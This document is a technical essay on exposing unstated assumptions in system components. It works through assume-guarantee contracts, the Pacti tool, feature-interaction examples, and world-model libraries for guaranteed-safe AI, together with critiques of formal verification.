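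DeVries's dissertation presents Phorcys, a program that avoids testing every combination of features by checking whether each feature can cause an interaction with any others. The results that a designer has to read therefore grow only in proportion to the number of features. In a model of a car's braking system, Phorcys found a three-way interaction that either the friction brakes or regenerative braking (which slows a hybrid car with its generator) could cause. A revised model still contained a three-way interaction, and a further revision contained none. Checking only pairs of features could have missed these interactions. Because this was one model of one system, it shows that the method works but not how common such interactions are.

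### Can anyone foresee the right assumptions?

Jia and Atlee (2003), in *Run-Time Management of Feature Interactions*, doubt that listing assumptions could ever be enough, calling it "impossible to foresee what assumptions are needed to guarantee interaction freedom". They reason that features are non-monotonic, so two features that work well together can start to conflict when someone adds a third. A list of assumptions that was sufficient for the first two features may therefore be insufficient for all three.

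Jia and Atlee propose to resolve conflicts between features while the system runs. Each feature consists of rules that specify what to change and under what conditions. It submits its proposed changes to a program called a feature interaction manager instead of making them itself. The manager checks whether the proposed changes contradict one another or break a restriction already in force, then resolves conflicts by priority, as in Hay and Atlee's method. Developers can write a feature without knowing about the others, and can write the manager without knowing about any of the features. Jia and Atlee built a prototype for an internet telephone system.

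They acknowledge that a general-purpose rule does not produce ideal results, and leave open whether users would accept those results. The approach also requires features to report their intentions accurately. A more basic limitation is that the manager compares only proposed changes and restrictions. "Start the fan" and "call the police" are compatible, so a manager in the smart home would approve both. The fault is in what the alarm infers from movement, which is not part of either proposal.

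Computing the weakest assumption partly answers Jia and Atlee's objection, because nobody has to foresee the assumption. Suppose an engineer gives the program a model of the alarm, which calls the police after any movement, and the property that the police get a call only after a break-in. Once something has moved, no environment can stop the alarm from calling. Step 2 therefore treats any movement before a break-in as an error, and the program derives the assumption that nothing moves until someone breaks in. The engineer doesn't have to think of a fan to get this result, and anyone on the temperature team who read the assumption would have a good chance of seeing that it was false.

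The answer works only within the model, so someone has to include movement as an event and state the requirement about false alarms. The proof also holds only if the environment can do no more than perform or refuse the actions it shares with the component, and many features do more. Call forwarding replaces a rule of the basic service, and the email program's forwarding feature overrides a function that handles incoming mail. These features change the component from which the program computed the assumption, so an engineer has to start again. Jia and Atlee's objection still applies to such features.

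As a compromise for unpredictable environments, Giannakopoulou and colleagues suggest computing the assumption in advance and having a monitor check it while the system runs. If the environment violates the assumption, the monitor can raise a warning or trigger a fallback. This would work for the enrolment procedure, where the monitor can observe every change to the number of students. It would not work for the alarm unless the monitor had an independent way to detect burglars.

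### Components that nobody specified

All these methods start from a statement of what a component does or what it is for. A machine-learned component may have no such statement. The object detector in Kästner and colleagues' image-captioning system, for example, had no specification that an engineer could check for missing cases and no property from which to compute a weakest assumption.

The system as a whole can still have a requirement, such as that captions mention only things that are in the picture. An analyst can negate this requirement and work backwards to the possible causes. Either the detector reported an object that was not there, or the sentence model added one. But the search soon reaches behaviour that nobody designed. In one experiment, correcting the detector's output by hand made the caption worse, perhaps because the sentence model had learned from output that contained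 the usual mistakes. If so, the sentence model depended on those mistakes. Interviews with the developers would have missed this assumption, because no engineer ever held it, even unconsciously.

Most learned components work only on inputs that resemble their training data, but writing this down as an assumption gives an engineer little to check until somebody defines "resemble".

Engineers can also ask a language model which assumptions a specification leaves unstated. A computed assumption can use only the terms in the engineers' own model, so if that model contains only movement, a language model may add things like fans and cats. Someone still has to check each suggestion, for example by finding out whether there is a fan in the room.

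Well-known failures are a poor test of this approach. Accounts of the fan, the "#" key and Ariane 501 have been in print for many years, so a language model that names the missing assumption may be drawing on a description in its training data. A fair test would use interactions first reported after the model was trained, and count how many harmless assumptions it listed for each one that mattered.

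## Writing assumptions into component contracts

An identified assumption helps others only if it is documented with the component. The Ariane partners knew that horizontal bias was a risk, but the inertial unit's specification omitted the limit. A contract has a fixed place for such limits, beside the component's guarantees. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) describes missing information about conditions of use as a recurring reason why manufacturers and suppliers have to rework designs together.

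### Environments, implementations and refinement

A contract is a pair (A, G), where A is an assumption about the environment and G is what the component guarantees if A is true. An environment satisfies the contract if A is true of everything the environment can do. An implementation satisfies the contract if G is true whenever the implementation runs in such an environment. Benveniste and colleagues call a contract consistent if at least one implementation satisfies it, and compatible if at least one environment does. Compatibility is easy to achieve because one environment is enough, so even an alarm that works only in a sealed, empty vault has a compatible contract.

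A component need not satisfy its guarantee G when its assumption A is false, so replacing G with G ∨ ¬A does not change which implementations are acceptable. A contract written this way is called saturated. Its guarantee can be false only when A is true.

Refinement determines when one component can safely replace another. For saturated contracts, as Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023) explain in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, (A, G) refines (A′, G′) if

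A′ ⇒ A and G ⇒ G′

A replacement component must work in every environment where the original contract applies, and guarantee at least as much. The Ariane 4 inertial unit would have failed this test as a component for Ariane 5. The new rocket needed a unit that worked at its velocities, and an accurately stated assumption for the old unit would have excluded those velocities.

### How one component discharges another's assumption

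The rule for combining contracts goes back to Abadi and Lamport (1993), in *Composing Specifications*. They point out that each component is part of the others' environments. The joint assumption therefore has to ensure that the outside world together with either component is a suitable environment for the other. For saturated contracts, the result is:

- Joint guarantee: G₁ ∧ G₂
- Joint assumption: (A₁ ∧ A₂) ∨ ¬(G₁ ∧ G₂)

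The joint assumption is that G₁ → A₂ and G₂ → A₁ are both true. If both guarantees are true, A₁ and A₂ must also be true. If G₁ is false, G₁ → A₂ is trivially true. A saturated G₁ can be false only when A₁ is true, so G₂ → A₁ is true as well. The same reasoning applies if G₂ is false. So the outside world has to provide A₁ and A₂ only when both components keep their guarantees.

When components are connected, each one's guarantees can meet some of the other's assumptions, so the outside world has to meet only the rest. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela et al., 2023) gives an example with two buffers in a row. The upstream buffer assumes that its input is at most 2 and guarantees that its output is no larger than its input. The downstream buffer makes the same guarantee but assumes an input of at most 1. Because the upstream buffer never increases the signal, the pair's joint assumption is that the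 original input is at most 1. If the downstream buffer could accept anything up to 3, the upstream buffer would fully meet its assumption, and the pair would need only the upstream buffer's own limit of 2.

### The fan and the alarm as contracts

Suppose that the alarm is on only when the owners are out, so any person in the room counts as a burglar. The two contracts, before saturation, are:

| | Alarm | Fan |
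|---|---|---|
| Assumption | M → B (only people move in the room) | none |
| Guarantee | P ↔ B (the system calls the police exactly when there is a burglar) | F ↔ H (the fan turns exactly when the room is above 24 °C) |

A shared description adds that something moves exactly when there is a burglar or the fan is turning, M ↔ (B ∨ F). This leaves four situations:

| Room | Burglar | Movement | Alarm's assumption | Joint assumption |
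|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 °C or below | no | no | true | true |
| 24 °C or below | yes | yes | true | true |
| above 24 °C | no | yes | false | false |
| above 24 °C | yes | yes | true | true |

In a hot room without a burglar, the fan meets its guarantee. The alarm's assumption is false, so its saturated guarantee counts as true. Both parts of the joint assumption are therefore false, so the composition excludes this situation.

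The remaining condition is H → B, meaning that there is a burglar whenever the room is above 24 °C. The same formula appeared earlier as an absurd consequence of combining the two features' premises, but here it is a condition of use. The owner can't control when there is a burglar, so they can meet the condition only by keeping the room at or below 24 °C.

A compatibility checker will accept the composition because the joint assumption can hold in a cool room. Somebody has to read that assumption and notice that it excludes the hot weather for which the owner bought the fan. A refinement check can catch this automatically if the customer's needs are also written as a contract. If that contract requires correct police calls in rooms of up to 35 °C, its assumption does not imply H → B, and the check fails.

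This depends on the shared description. If nobody records that a turning fan counts as movement in the room, the fan's guarantee has no connection with M, and the outside world has to satisfy only M → B, the alarm's original assumption. An installer who knows that the house has no pets will accept that assumption, and the check will pass, even though the fan will still set off the alarm on hot days and bring the police.

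### When each component relies on the other

The upstream buffer does not depend on the downstream one, but many components depend on each other. Imagine two thermostats that each copy the other's setting once a second, both starting at 20 °C. Each satisfies the statement "if the other's setting never exceeds 24 °C, mine never will". An engineer would like to conclude that neither setting ever exceeds 24 °C. *A Logical View of Composition* gives the general form of this argument, with M₁ and M₂ as the guarantees of the two components:

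from M₂ ⇒ M₁ and M₁ ⇒ M₂, conclude M₁ ∧ M₂

This is invalid in ordinary logic because M₁ and M₂ could both be false. The composition formula does not allow it either, because it gives the joint assumption M₁ ∨ M₂, so something outside the pair would have to make at least one of them true.

Jayadev Misra and K. Mani Chandy avoided this problem in 1981 by using induction over time. Both thermostats start below 24 °C. If neither has exceeded 24 °C so far, each copies a setting of at most 24 °C, so neither exceeds it in the next second. The circular argument is sound because each thermostat's next setting depends only on the other's earlier settings.

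The circular rule fails if the guarantee is instead "my setting will eventually reach 22 °C". The rule implies that both thermostats will reach 22 °C, because each would if the other did, but both stay at 20 °C forever. The induction works for a safety property such as "never above 24 °C" because any violation has a first moment, and neither component can be the first to violate it. A promise that something will eventually happen has no first moment of violation, so the induction doesn't apply.

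Even for safety properties, the wording of the contract matters. Abadi and Lamport originally used the form "E implies M", where E is the assumption and M the guarantee. In *Conjoining Specifications* (1995), they explain that this form lets a system violate its guarantee as long as the environment violates the assumption later. One thermostat could jump to 30 °C and the other could copy it. Both assumptions would then be false, so both implications would be true. Abadi and Lamport's improved form requires M to stay true at least one step longer than E, which rules out the jump.

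A sound rule may fail to prove a true statement. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* found that several rules already used to verify large systems have this weakness, typically for liveness properties. Pacti, the tool that accompanies the buffer example, avoids the problem by not composing components that feed each other inputs if their assumptions restrict those inputs. It would therefore reject the thermostats even though their safety argument is sound.

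### What others may change, and in what order they may call

Cliff Jones's rely-guarantee conditions, from the early 1980s, adapt contracts to programs that share variables. A rely condition states what other programs may change while this one runs, and a guarantee condition states what this program may change. For the university's enrolment procedure, they could be:

- Rely: size′(c) = size(c)
- Guarantee: size′(c) is either size(c) or size(c) + 1, and no limit changes

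An engineer then checks whether each program's guarantee implies the other's rely condition. Two simultaneous runs of enrol fail this check, because the guarantee allows size(c) to increase and the rely condition does not. The engineer can therefore find on paper the fault that let a 31st student into biology. If enrol uses a lock, it can rely on size(c) staying the same while it holds the lock, and guarantee that it changes size(c) only during that time. The check then succeeds, because only one program at a time can hold the lock.

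The engineer also has to reconsider the postcondition. "size(c) is one higher than before" may be false by the time anyone checks it, because another student can enrol as soon as the procedure releases the lock. "Ann is enrolled" is safer, since other students' enrolments do not affect it. Every statement in the proof has to remain true under any change that the rely condition permits.

Unlike change axioms, rely conditions don't list the procedures that may alter a variable, so adding a procedure doesn't require updating a central list. Someone still has to compare the new procedure's guarantee with the existing rely conditions.

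Sometimes the order of events matters more than the values of variables. Luca de Alfaro and Thomas Henzinger's interface automata describe that order with a state diagram whose arrows show which calls the component makes and accepts in each state. The environment must not make a call that the current state does not accept. As Benveniste and colleagues put it, a single object specifies both the assumptions and the guarantees.

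To combine two diagrams, a program looks for joint states in which one component makes a call that the other does not accept. It removes these states and any others from which no environment could prevent the error. If the starting state remains, some environment can use the pair safely, so the components count as compatible.

The voice-mail service expects a mailbox number, "#", a passcode and another "#". If its diagram does not allow the call to end between the two presses, the calling card causes an error by ending the call at the first "#". The components still count as compatible because a caller can avoid the error by never pressing "#", although such a caller cannot hear any messages. As with the fan, somebody has to read the remaining condition on the caller to notice the problem.

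A more realistic diagram would let callers hang up at any time. The program would then find no error and impose no condition, even though the traveller still could not reach the mailbox. To detect that failure, engineers would have to check separately that a caller who enters the right codes eventually hears the messages.

### Computing contracts with Pacti

Pacti, an open-source Python package, computes the joint contract of a system's components and expresses it using only the inputs and outputs of the combined system. Many earlier contract tools instead check a decomposition that an engineer supplies. Pacti can also compute a quotient, the contract for a missing component, from the contracts for the whole system and its existing parts.

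Incer and colleagues used a quotient to specify the object detector of a self-driving car that approaches a crosswalk. With d as the distance to the crosswalk, between 1 and 10, and t as the rate at which the detector recognises pedestrians, the contracts include these conditions:

- The car must behave safely towards a pedestrian with a probability of at least 0.99(1 − 0.1d).
- The controller achieves a probability of at least 1.58t − 0.622, assuming that t is at least 0.6.

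Setting the controller's probability equal to the required one gives t ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d. The detector must therefore recognise about 96% of pedestrians at a distance of 1 and about 70% at a distance of 5. Beyond a distance of about 6.7, the controller's minimum of 60% applies. The numbers mainly illustrate the method, since the required probability of safe behaviour falls to zero at a distance of 10.

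The method gives a learned component a checkable specification without anyone defining what a pedestrian looks like. Engineers measure t on a set of test images and compare it with the contract. But applying the result to a real street also assumes that pedestrians there resemble those in the test set, and the contract does not include that assumption.

When *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) appeared, Pacti could handle only linear inequalities such as these. Narter, Zhao and Incer extended it in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (2026) to statements about time, such as "the car stops at the next step" or "the road is clear again and again". In their main example, an emergency braking system, a supervisor reads the distance d to an obstacle and sends speed commands to the vehicle. The supervisor treats the road as clear if the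 obstacle is more than 15 metres away, and may then command any speed between d/10 and d/5 metres per second. The vehicle assumes that a command to keep moving is never below 2 metres per second.

When an obstacle is 16 metres away, the supervisor may command 1.6 metres per second, which violates the vehicle's assumption. Pacti adds a condition that is in neither component's contract, that the obstacle is at least 20 metres away whenever the road counts as clear. Since the road counts as clear beyond 15 metres, no obstacle may ever be between 15 and 20 metres away.

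A car driving towards a parked lorry would violate this condition every time. By the paper's figures, a car d metres from the lorry covers between d/10 − 0.5 and d/5 + 0.5 metres in a second. From 20 metres it therefore advances between 1.5 and 4.5 metres and ends up in the forbidden range, and a car starting further away cannot skip that range. Narter and colleagues describe most of their numbers as illustrative, so this does not reveal a fault in a real car. They include the same condition in the target contract, and the refinement check then succeeds. The check exposed an unstated assumption but did not test whether it was reasonable.

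### Checking assumptions while the system runs

If engineers cannot prove that an assumption will remain true, they can install a monitor to check it during operation. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) does this for agents built on large language models. Its monitor distinguishes a failed assumption from a violated guarantee, and treats the contract as active until it has permanently established one or the other. If such a monitor reported a failed assumption on a hot day, an engineer investigating the burglar alarm's false call would know to look outside the alarm. Engineers can also use contracts to diagnose faults, and *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) presents a framework for this, implemented in Pacti.

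The monitor must be able to observe whether the assumption is true, which the alarm's own motion sensor cannot do. Composition helps because the joint assumption leads to the condition that the room never exceeds 24 °C, which a thermometer can check. The system could then warn the owner on hot days that the alarm is unreliable, if somebody had recorded that the fan moves.

Monitors also cannot observe the future. Suppose an agent guarantees that every refund request eventually gets a response. The monitor cannot report a violation while the session continues, because the response may still come. *Bounded Loops* (2026) adds that a monitor's verdict applies only to the run it observes, not all possible runs. Months without an alert do not prove that the assumption will hold tomorrow.

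A monitor may also read a record that differs from what actually happened. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent's payment that the system records as within budget, although the service may have charged additional fees. The paper connects this with Zave and Jackson's distinction between specifications and requirements. It proposes that software modules come with guarantees, so that engineers can derive many of a deployment's assumptions by composing them. Somebody still has to accept responsibility for the assumptions that no module guarantees.

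Detecting a violated assumption is useful only if the system can respond safely, unlike the Ariane 5 inertial units, which shut down.

### What contracts detect and what they cost

Contracts are useful for detecting clashes between conditions that engineers have already written down in the same terms. If the contracts for call screening and Area Number Calling each reserved the only database query, a tool could compare them automatically and repeat the comparison whenever a component changed.

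For the fan and the alarm, contracts mostly redistribute the work. The alarm's designers no longer have to think of fans, but the fan's designers have to record that the blades move, and somebody has to judge the joint assumption. This is probably an improvement, since people who build fans know that the blades move. However, they gain little by recording it, because the false alarms affect customers of a different product.

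Writing contracts takes considerable effort. Benveniste and colleagues specified a simple parking garage and found even that much too complex to handle without a tool. They report that industrial partners in a European research project thought contracts substantially improved their requirements. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many failures the contracts prevented. In a 2008 industry survey that they cite, 63% of integration, test and verification tasks in the car industry ran late. But the survey listed project management as a cause of delay more often than integration, and contracts would help less with project management.

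Checking can also lose precision. The exact formulas for a joint contract are much longer than the original contracts, so Pacti returns a simpler contract with weaker guarantees or stronger assumptions about the environment. Narter and colleagues tested their extension on thousands of small random problems and found no unsound results. But when it derived a condition strong enough to ensure a requirement, the condition was exact in only 35.3% of the non-trivial cases. In the others, it was stricter than necessary, so a computed assumption may exclude harmless environments.

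The braking example took less than a second to compute. In a series of artificial problems with true-or-false variables, computation took 0.06 seconds when there were two variables to eliminate, 27 seconds when there were six, and more than ten minutes when there were eight. Computation remained fast for problems with linear inequalities over the same range. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) addresses another part of the work by using contracts to infer, one component at a time, the invariants that a safety proof needs.

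## Exposing assumptions in libraries of world models

A proof that a component's surroundings satisfy its assumption needs a formal description of those surroundings. For an AI system that drives a car or manages a power grid, writing this description is a large project in itself. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make it part of an approach to AI safety that has three components:

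- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof (or a bound on the probability of failure) that the AI system meets the safety specification relative to the world model

In Zave and Jackson's terms, the world model is W, the safety specification is, despite its name, the requirement R, and the AI system's behaviour takes the place of S. Suppose an AI system proposes a schedule for a country's power stations. The verifier tries to prove that the schedule would not overload any transmission line in the world model. The operator uses the schedule only if the proof succeeds, and nobody has to understand how the AI system found it.

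The proof is about the model, so its value depends on whether it carries over to the real grid. Let F be the set of changes that can really happen and G the set of changes that the world model allows. If nothing in G leads to harm, then nothing in F does either, provided that

F ⊆ G

A model with this property over-approximates the world, meaning that it allows everything that can happen and may also allow things that never do. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the safety specification, and to over-approximate conservatively where feasible.

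A world model that predicts accurately can still be unfit for a safety proof. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) studies models that an AI system learns from games. Even if such a model gives the right minimum cost of winning, a proof based on it may not hold for the game. A proof that something is impossible carries over if the model covers every transition in the game and keeps the same starting point and goals. For the paper's own proofs, the model only has to reproduce the game's best winning sequences.

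### Why the models come in parts

Engineers have written entire world models by hand for controlled environments, such as those of some aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues think this method gives the best understanding of a model's assumptions, but that it may be impossible for systems that deal directly with people, economies or ecosystems. They also expect a single system to combine models of different quality, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

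A team modelling a hospital could reuse other teams' models of pumps, power supplies and staff rotas from a library of components. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann also wants verified components to keep their guarantees when they move between organisations, so that one team can build on another's work or a regulator can accept a company's safety case.

Ammann's document, from May 2026, is the current plan of a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, that began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Its theory teams are designing languages in which people and AI systems can write world models, safety specifications and proofs. The languages have to combine discrete and continuous systems, and handle both Bayesian uncertainty, where the modeller can assign probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, where the modeller can't. Ammann compares the ambition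 to the relational model of 1970, which most business databases now use.

The programme has changed course twice. It first cancelled a strand of machine-learning research and moved £18 million to the modelling and proof tools. Its then director, David Dalrymple, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have many of the abilities the cancelled research was meant to develop. The programme then dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, where, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, eight projects now share £22 million. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists some theory projects as closed and others, including one on the mathematics of composing systems, as active.

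The programme has switched to cybersecurity, where success would be weak evidence that people can build adequate models of physical surroundings, because software engineers control far more of a program's environment than anyone controls of a power grid's. Earlier projects on physical applications are continuing to their planned end. In one, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of supply-chain processes with mathematical models.

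### What an omission means in a description of the world

A component of a world model consists entirely of domain assumptions. Unlike an alarm or a telephone feature, it performs no action that could malfunction, but its description of the world can be false.

Suppose a library contains a heater component. With T as the temperature of a room and T′ as the temperature one minute later, it has the equation

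T′ = T + 1 when the heater is on

The equation rules out any effect from windows without mentioning them, because it allows only one value of T′. *Double Categories of Open Systems* (2025) defines a closed system as one whose interactions with the outside world are "absent or at least neglected". The heater's modeller neglected the windows for convenience, but in a proof this has the same consequences as claiming that windows don't affect the temperature.

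Another component in the same library may describe that very influence:

T′ = T − 2 when the window is open

Like the tight specifications for dropping one course and joining another, the two equations contradict each other whenever the heater is on and the window is open. One remedy is to specify only each component's own contribution to the temperature change. The modelling tool then adds the contributions, +1 and −2, and the room cools by one degree a minute.

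A consistency check can find a contradiction between two components, but it can miss an omission. The window's modeller may have been interested only in fresh air and written nothing about temperature. The two components then fit together without conflict, and the verifier works with a room that warms by one degree a minute while the real room cools.

It may seem that combining the components is what made the heater's description false. Let G₁ and G₂ be the sets of changes that two components allow. Asserting both descriptions allows only the changes in both sets, and

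if F ⊆ G₁ and F ⊆ G₂, then F ⊆ G₁ ∩ G₂

So if each description is true of the world, their combination is true too. If the combined model excludes something that can happen, at least one component already excluded it. The heater's description was false for any house with windows, although it may have matched every measurement its modeller took with the windows shut. We can call such a component correct only if we add the condition under which it was tested, and the library entry may omit that condition.

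Mathematicians are developing general theories of how to join such components. *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (2025) treats a composite system as components that interact through their interfaces according to a stated process. *Compositional System Dynamics* (2025) applies related ideas to diagrams for modelling stocks and flows, and describes software that lets teams build and share them. These theories make precise what a given set of connections means. But an influence that has no interface doesn't exist in the composite, so the modeller still has to know that the window needs a connection to the temperature.

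### Two pumps and a power supply

Probabilities bring a further difficulty, because true statements about two components do not determine how likely both are to fail. Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps, either of which is sufficient. The library's pump component gives a probability of 10⁻³ that a pump fails when it has to start. The safety specification allows a probability of at most 10⁻⁵ that both fail. An engineer uses the component twice and multiplies:

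10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶

The plant seems to meet its specification with a factor of ten to spare. But both pumps get their electricity from the same supply, which is down with a probability of 10⁻⁴. If the supply is down, both pumps fail. If it is working, they fail independently as before. The probability that both fail is therefore

10⁻⁴ + (1 − 10⁻⁴) × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁴

This is about 100 times the first answer and ten times what the specification allows. Almost all of it comes from the supply, so buying better pumps would hardly help.

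The calculation treats 10⁻³ as the probability of a fault in the pump itself. If the figure already included power cuts, the result would be nearly the same, about 1.008 × 10⁻⁴. The pump component would then give the correct failure probability for each pump, but the combined model would still be wrong by a factor of about 100.

Testing would probably not have revealed the problem. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure probability is below 10⁻³ takes about 3,000 starts without a failure. If each start had an independent 10⁻⁴ chance of coinciding with a power cut, there would be a 74% chance of no power cut in 3,000 starts. Testing the pair directly against a limit of 10⁻⁶ would take about three million starts without a failure.

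Neither copy of the pump component contains the false assumption that the two pumps fail independently, because a description of one pump need not mention a second. The engineer introduced the assumption by multiplying the failure rates, so a library that multiplies them by default would introduce it without anyone making a decision. Dalrymple and colleagues, discussing redundant parts such as different sensors on a self-driving car, state that the failure rates multiply only if they are independent.

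A declared list of what else can influence the pump would have exposed the mistake. If the component had declared "needs electrical power", the engineer would have had to connect each copy to a supply, and a program could have found that both connections led to the same one. The program could then have blocked the multiplication until someone described how the supply fails. This works only if both models use the same name for the same supply. If the supply is "switchboard B" in one model and "pump-room feed" in the other, the program will treat them as two supplies and allow the multiplication.

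### What a component could declare

The pump example suggests seven declarations. The table has an entry for each and compares them with three existing practices. Modelica is a language for modelling physical systems. FMI (Functional Mock-up Interface) is a standard for exchanging simulation models between programs. Causal models are diagrams with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences.

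| Declaration | Possible entry for the pump | Existing practice | What is proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the terms refer to | "fails" means no flow within 10 seconds of the start command | Modelica and FMI record names and units | a checkable link to the real object or event |
| Variables constrained | water flow | standard in all three | nothing new |
| What else may influence them | electrical power, flooding, blocked inlet | causal arrows; FMI can list the inputs that affect an output | influences outside the model, and a rule for unlisted ones |
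| Range of validity | water between 5 and 40 °C | Modelica and FMI allow limits on variables | limits on conditions that are not variables |
| Time scale | one start, then 24 hours of running | Modelica and FMI can store simulation times and step sizes | how long the description stays true |
| Independence | the pump's own faults are independent of the power supply's | causal models can mark unmeasured common causes | a check whenever someone combines components |
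| Evidence | 3,000 bench starts of this version, on mains power | usually free text or separate reports | a required entry for each claim |

The first declaration is harder to make than it looks, because two teams may write different designations for the same switchboard. Kaindl and Ferdigg (2020) make a related point in *Towards Requirements Engineering for Superintelligence Safety* about formal requirements for a very capable AI system. Formal logic removes ambiguity from the statements, but someone still has to connect terms such as "paperclip" with things in the real world, and this leaves loopholes.

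Modelica already partly addresses the question of other influences. A tank's model has a connector instead of a list of the pipes that may fill or drain it, and the software requires the flows at each connection to add up to zero, whatever the modeller attaches. In effect, the software generates the change axiom for the amount of water in the tank and updates it with every new pipe. This helps only with influences that pass through a connector. If water also evaporates and the tank's model does not provide for that, the calculated level will be wrong even though the flows balance.

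Causal models come closest to what the pumps need, because a missing arrow is an explicit claim that one variable has no direct influence on another. In one common notation, a double-headed arrow stands for an unmeasured common cause, so leaving it out is a claim that no such cause exists. But one team usually draws the whole diagram. If two teams draw separate diagrams and a third joins them, a variable in one may be a common cause of two variables in the other, so somebody has to recheck every missing arrow.

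For range and evidence, Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar request for the whole world model. They want it to represent its domain of applicability and the uncertainty about its different parts, because the designers' assumptions may hold only some of the time. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of learned models, concludes that the most defensible safety claims specify the domain, threat condition, time horizon and version that the tests covered. From an entry like "3,000 bench starts on mains power", the plant's engineer would learn that nobody had tested the pumps on the plant's own supply.

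### Components written by language models

Filling in seven declarations for each of thousands of components is a lot of work, and many people hope AI will do most of it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as programs for experts to audit. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) tested whether world models written by language models are faithful to the situations they describe.

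The researchers gave five language models plain-English descriptions of nine simple games and asked for a formal model of each, three times per game. Of the 135 results, 134 passed a strict mechanical check, which included whether the probabilities added up and all the actions were valid. Only 28 of the 134 had exactly the same structure as the researchers' reference model. The average agreement with the reference was 0.366 on a scale from 0 to 1.

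Names and ordering did not affect the score, but splitting one state into two lowered it even when the split was harmless, so the low score does not mean that most of the models were wrong. The main error was adding structure rather than omitting it, so the results provide little evidence of how often language models leave out an influence. They do show that a component can pass every mechanical check and still differ from what its author intended.

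A second test used situations that depended on local customs. In one, a robot arranges the seating for a dinner in Riyadh. The host company has asked for mixed seating, but a staff member says the venue prefers to separate men and women. Two language models produced visibly different diagrams of what could happen next. Across 14 such cases, naming the country changed the structure of most language models' output but hardly changed the automated scores for meaning. A reader of one of these components would need to know which parts came from the description and which from the language model's assumptions about the country. The evidence entry would be the place to record this.

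Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could look for cases where two candidate safety specifications differ. Engineers could compare two independently generated world models in the same way and treat each difference as a possible unstated assumption. This comparison would not reveal anything that both world models left out, and language models trained on similar text may well leave out the same things.

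### Phenomena that nobody has named

Like the formal methods for finding missing assumptions, all of these declarations are limited to assumptions that somebody has thought of. Critics of guaranteed safe AI think that this limit and the complexity of the world make its larger goals unachievable.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. For the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to rule out failures caused by bugs within the lander's software, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. In one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that the three-part framework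 only moves the problem to the world model, which someone still has to show matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer people to spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world that may be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good argument for writing assumptions down, but it doesn't apply to the ones the modeler left out. The first pump calculation contained no statement about electricity for a reader to dispute.

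They also reply that a world model can include uncertainty about itself. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, they say, then a plan that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this is about 37%. The formula itself assumes that the chance of an error at each step is at most ε given that all earlier steps were correct. If ε is only the overall chance of an error at each step, the best guarantee is 1 − nε, which is zero here. Omitting an influence also rarely produces just small random errors. For example, a model without the fan is wrong about the burglar alarm on every hot day.

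Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* puts more weight on conservative models. A model need not predict a system's exact temperature if it gives a correct upper bound, such as 50 degrees. Where probabilities are unknown, a model can use imprecise probabilities, which are ranges or sets of probabilities instead of single numbers.

In the pump example, if the engineer knows only that each pump fails with a probability of 10⁻³, for whatever reason, then the probability that both fail is somewhere between 0 and 10⁻³. The upper limit applies if they always fail together. A verifier that used this range would not certify the plant, since the specification allows only 10⁻⁵. The engineer would then have to justify a stronger claim about how the failures are related, and might well ask about the power supply. The drawback is that a plant whose pumps had nothing in common would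 also fail the check until someone had argued that they were independent.

Between independence and complete ignorance, the engineer can set aside a probability for causes that nobody has listed. If unlisted common causes have a probability of at most 10⁻⁵, both pumps fail with a probability of at most

10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁶ = 1.11 × 10⁻⁴

Reliability engineers do something similar when they assume that a fixed share of a part's failures will also affect its backup. This share can account for causes they haven't listed, such as a flood or a bad batch of lubricant. But they have to estimate it from records of comparable plants, and a new kind of AI system may have no comparable predecessors.

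A bound can also be conservative about one route to harm and leave out another. Ammann suggests that one could guarantee that a virus will not infect people by showing that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. This test would wrongly exclude some useful therapies, but it avoids simulating a whole body. Dickson's article, however, mentions that a DNA sequence can also do harm if someone inserts it directly into a cell's DNA. The test does not address that route because it only checks whether a virus can enter a cell by itself.

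Narrower claims need fewer assumptions. A commenter on Dickson's article objects that Dalrymple and colleagues claimed only that a DNA synthesis machine could provably refuse to make certain pathogens, which is a weaker claim than the one Dickson attacks. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of Dalrymple's, has in mind a machine that makes only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. Proving that a machine keeps to a list requires a model of the machine and of possible tampering, but not of the human body. The board is then responsible for judging which sequences are safe, and the proof does not show that it judges correctly.

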